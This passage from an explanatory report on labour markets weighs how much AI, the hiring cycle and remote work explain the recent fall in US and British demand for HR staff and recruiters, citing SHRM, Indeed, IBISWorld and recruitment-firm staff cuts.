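Sources also disagree about HR business partners, who advise the managers of one part of a company on staffing. Van der Merwe finds the sharpest and most consistent declines among them and in senior HR roles, although demand for regional business partners grew by 16.4%. The staffing firm Robert Half lists HR business partners, HR directors and recruiters among the HR roles in highest demand over the past 12 months. Each organisation's findings suit its business, since Robert Half earns fees for filling such posts and AIHR earns money when generalists retrain as specialists. In Robert Half figures reported by Fortune (2026), HR scored 56% among the kinds of staff employers wanted to hire, well below technology at 78% but slightly above administrative and customer support at 52%.

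Few employers ask HR applicants for AI skills. In December 2025, SHRM found them in 3.1% of new HR advertisements, compared with 2.3% of all advertisements. The share was 4.0% for HR managers and 1.1% for assistants and clerks. Indeed Hiring Lab found AI-related terms in 9% of HR advertisements that month, against nearly 45% in data and analytics, but its count may include advertisements that mention AI for other reasons. In van der Merwe's data, AI makes up less than 1% of the skills listed for HR jobs. That figure is lower partly because it is a share of all skills listed, and each advertisement lists many. If one advertisement in ten asked for a single AI skill, and each listed 15 skills, AI would make up 0.7% of the skills listed.

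Employers ask for human skills far more often. Among advertisements for HR managers, 77% mention initiative and leadership and 69% mention communication. This fits van der Merwe's argument that AI changes HR work mostly by taking over some of its tasks, but advertisements asked for leadership long before language models existed.

### Recruitment firms and cuts in HR departments

Official statistics combine recruiters with other HR specialists, so the best evidence on recruiters alone comes from recruiting agencies. Their revenue closely follows hiring. IBISWorld, a market research company, reports that revenue at US employment and recruiting agencies rose by 52% in 2021, when workers were scarce and many were quitting. Revenue then fell for several years as interest rates rose and companies hired less. IBISWorld expects it to grow by 3.9% in 2026, to $34 billion.

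Executive search firms, which recruit senior managers, employ 33,263 people in the United States, according to IBISWorld. The number has fallen by an average of 3.4% a year since 2021, or about 16% in total. *Will AI replace headhunters?* (Sellers, 2026) cites a report that 67% of search firms were using AI tools at the start of 2026, but this is weak evidence that AI caused the decline. The figure includes firms that use the tools only a little, and the industry's trade body only launched its introductory AI course in June. The tools mainly scan profiles and draw up a first list of candidates, and headhunters still have to persuade people who are happy in their jobs to consider leaving.

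The decline seems to have continued despite a record year for chief executive vacancies. Sellers reports that 446 chief executives left listed US companies in 2025, up from 373 the year before. But companies can promote an insider without a search, and chief executives are only a small part of the market.

Several large recruitment companies have cut staff. Gulf Times reports that the British company Hays reduced its worldwide workforce of consultants by 14% after March 2025, and PageGroup, also British, cut its staff by about 7.5% in 2025. The American firm ManpowerGroup made cuts in the United States and Europe, with restructuring charges of $16 million, mostly for severance. Robert Half also cut jobs, but at its consulting arm Protiviti, so these weren't necessarily recruiters. None of these figures separates the effect of AI from that of a broad fall in clients' hiring. Bain's *Global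 Job Market Trends* (2026) finds that job advertisements in the third quarter were lower than a year earlier in seven of ten major markets.

Cuts within companies' own HR departments are harder to count, because employers usually announce a total without saying which departments will shrink. IBM is an exception. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the Wall Street Journal in May 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred HR employees. He added that IBM's total employment had risen because the company invested the savings in areas such as programming and sales. The case shows that AI can replace some HR work at a large company that builds such software for itself, but a few hundred jobs at one firm would not show up in national figures.

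The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard is a broader test that included HR professionals. For them, as for other occupations, chatbot use had no detectable effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024. The estimates for single occupations are less precise than the overall result. In the 2025 version, with records to June 2024, they could generally exclude only effects larger than 6%. Comparing workers' pay and hours would also miss a department that used AI instead of replacing someone who had left, because the remaining staff would keep their pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard partly addressed this by comparing whole workplaces, and found no difference in total employment between those with high and low chatbot use. But a workplace could lose a few HR staff without any visible change in its total employment.

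### Remote work among HR staff

HR staff are much more likely to work remotely than US workers overall. SHRM reports that 49% of them worked remotely for at least some of their hours in the year to September 2025, and about half of those worked fully remotely. Among all US workers, under 23% worked remotely at all.

Remote work could raise the demand for HR staff. Firms have to decide who may work where, apply the tax and employment laws of each state where employees live, and introduce newcomers to colleagues they rarely meet. Remote jobs can also attract applicants from a wider area. But when HR staff don't need to be in the building, one central team can serve many offices, or the firm can outsource the work.

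There is little evidence for either effect. HR employment grew much faster than total employment after the pandemic, and the hiring boom fits the timing of that growth better than extra HR work created by remote work does. HR employment grew little at first, when office work moved home almost overnight, then rose sharply in the second half of 2021, when employers were competing for staff. HR staff are also common in mining and oil extraction, where few people can work from home, so regulation and specialised workforces probably affect the size of an HR department more than remote work does.

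Some evidence suggests that employers still value HR staff who are close to the business. Van der Merwe gives this as the reason demand grew for regional business partners while it fell for other business partners. But the evidence covers only one role over a short period, and a regional adviser may also work from home.

If remote work makes beginners less attractive to employers, as Lambert and Schindler argue, HR should be one of the fields affected. Their argument concerns graduates starting as HR specialists, whom SHRM doesn't count separately from experienced ones. The strong employment of HR assistants is a poor test of the argument, because many assistants have no bachelor's degree and will never become specialists.

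### How much could be due to AI

The hiring cycle explains most of the fall in HR advertisements, which peaked in 2022 and declined until the end of 2024. Few employers had rebuilt recruitment around AI during that period. Sellers cites Australian research from December 2024 in which most organisations weren't yet using AI to screen, shortlist or interview candidates. HR advertisements began to recover in 2025. If AI had been the main cause, they should have kept falling as the technology improved and agents spread.

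Differences between countries also suggest that factors other than AI affect demand for recruiters. According to Gulf Times, the number of recruiter jobs advertised on Indeed had been falling in Britain for at least a year, while in the United States it had been rising since December 2025. Employers in both countries can buy the same AI tools, but British employers have paid higher payroll taxes since April 2025 and have cut graduate recruitment for several years.

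AI could still be holding back the recovery. In June 2026, HR advertisements on Indeed were 8 points further below their pre-pandemic level than advertisements in general. Some of that gap may also come from the business cycle, because recruiters' work depends on how many people firms hire, and hiring has stayed low even where vacancies have recovered. In SHRM's figures, HR employment was about 2%, or roughly 40,000 people, below its long-run trend in September 2025. AI's net effect on HR employment by then was probably no larger than that, unless other forces, such as new regulation, were pushing employment above the trend.

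Recruiters' work can change even if the net effect is small. In the example at the start of this section, a firm with a fifth fewer hires still needed 12.5 recruiters because each hire took longer. AI may be saving time on interviews and advertisements while extra applications take up the time saved. Bersin reports that some employers are moving coordinators into live interviewing and holding more interviews in person to catch fraudulent candidates, which also adds hours. He says AI interviewers "are not working out as hoped", although the trial in the Philippines found they did at least as well as recruiters for one kind of job.

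ERE's *What's Happening to Talent Acquisition Careers?* (2026), an analysis from a publication for recruiters, finds that recruiting jobs may have almost finished returning to their pre-pandemic trend, unless AI has permanently reduced the number of recruiters companies need. The number of hires per recruiter would help show whether it has. If firms start hiring as many people as before with fewer recruiters, without passing the work to agencies or managers, AI will have cut the hours each hire takes. American job advertisements for recruiters have risen since December, which looks more like an ordinary recovery, but the rise is too recent to show how many recruiters firms will want once hiring picks up.
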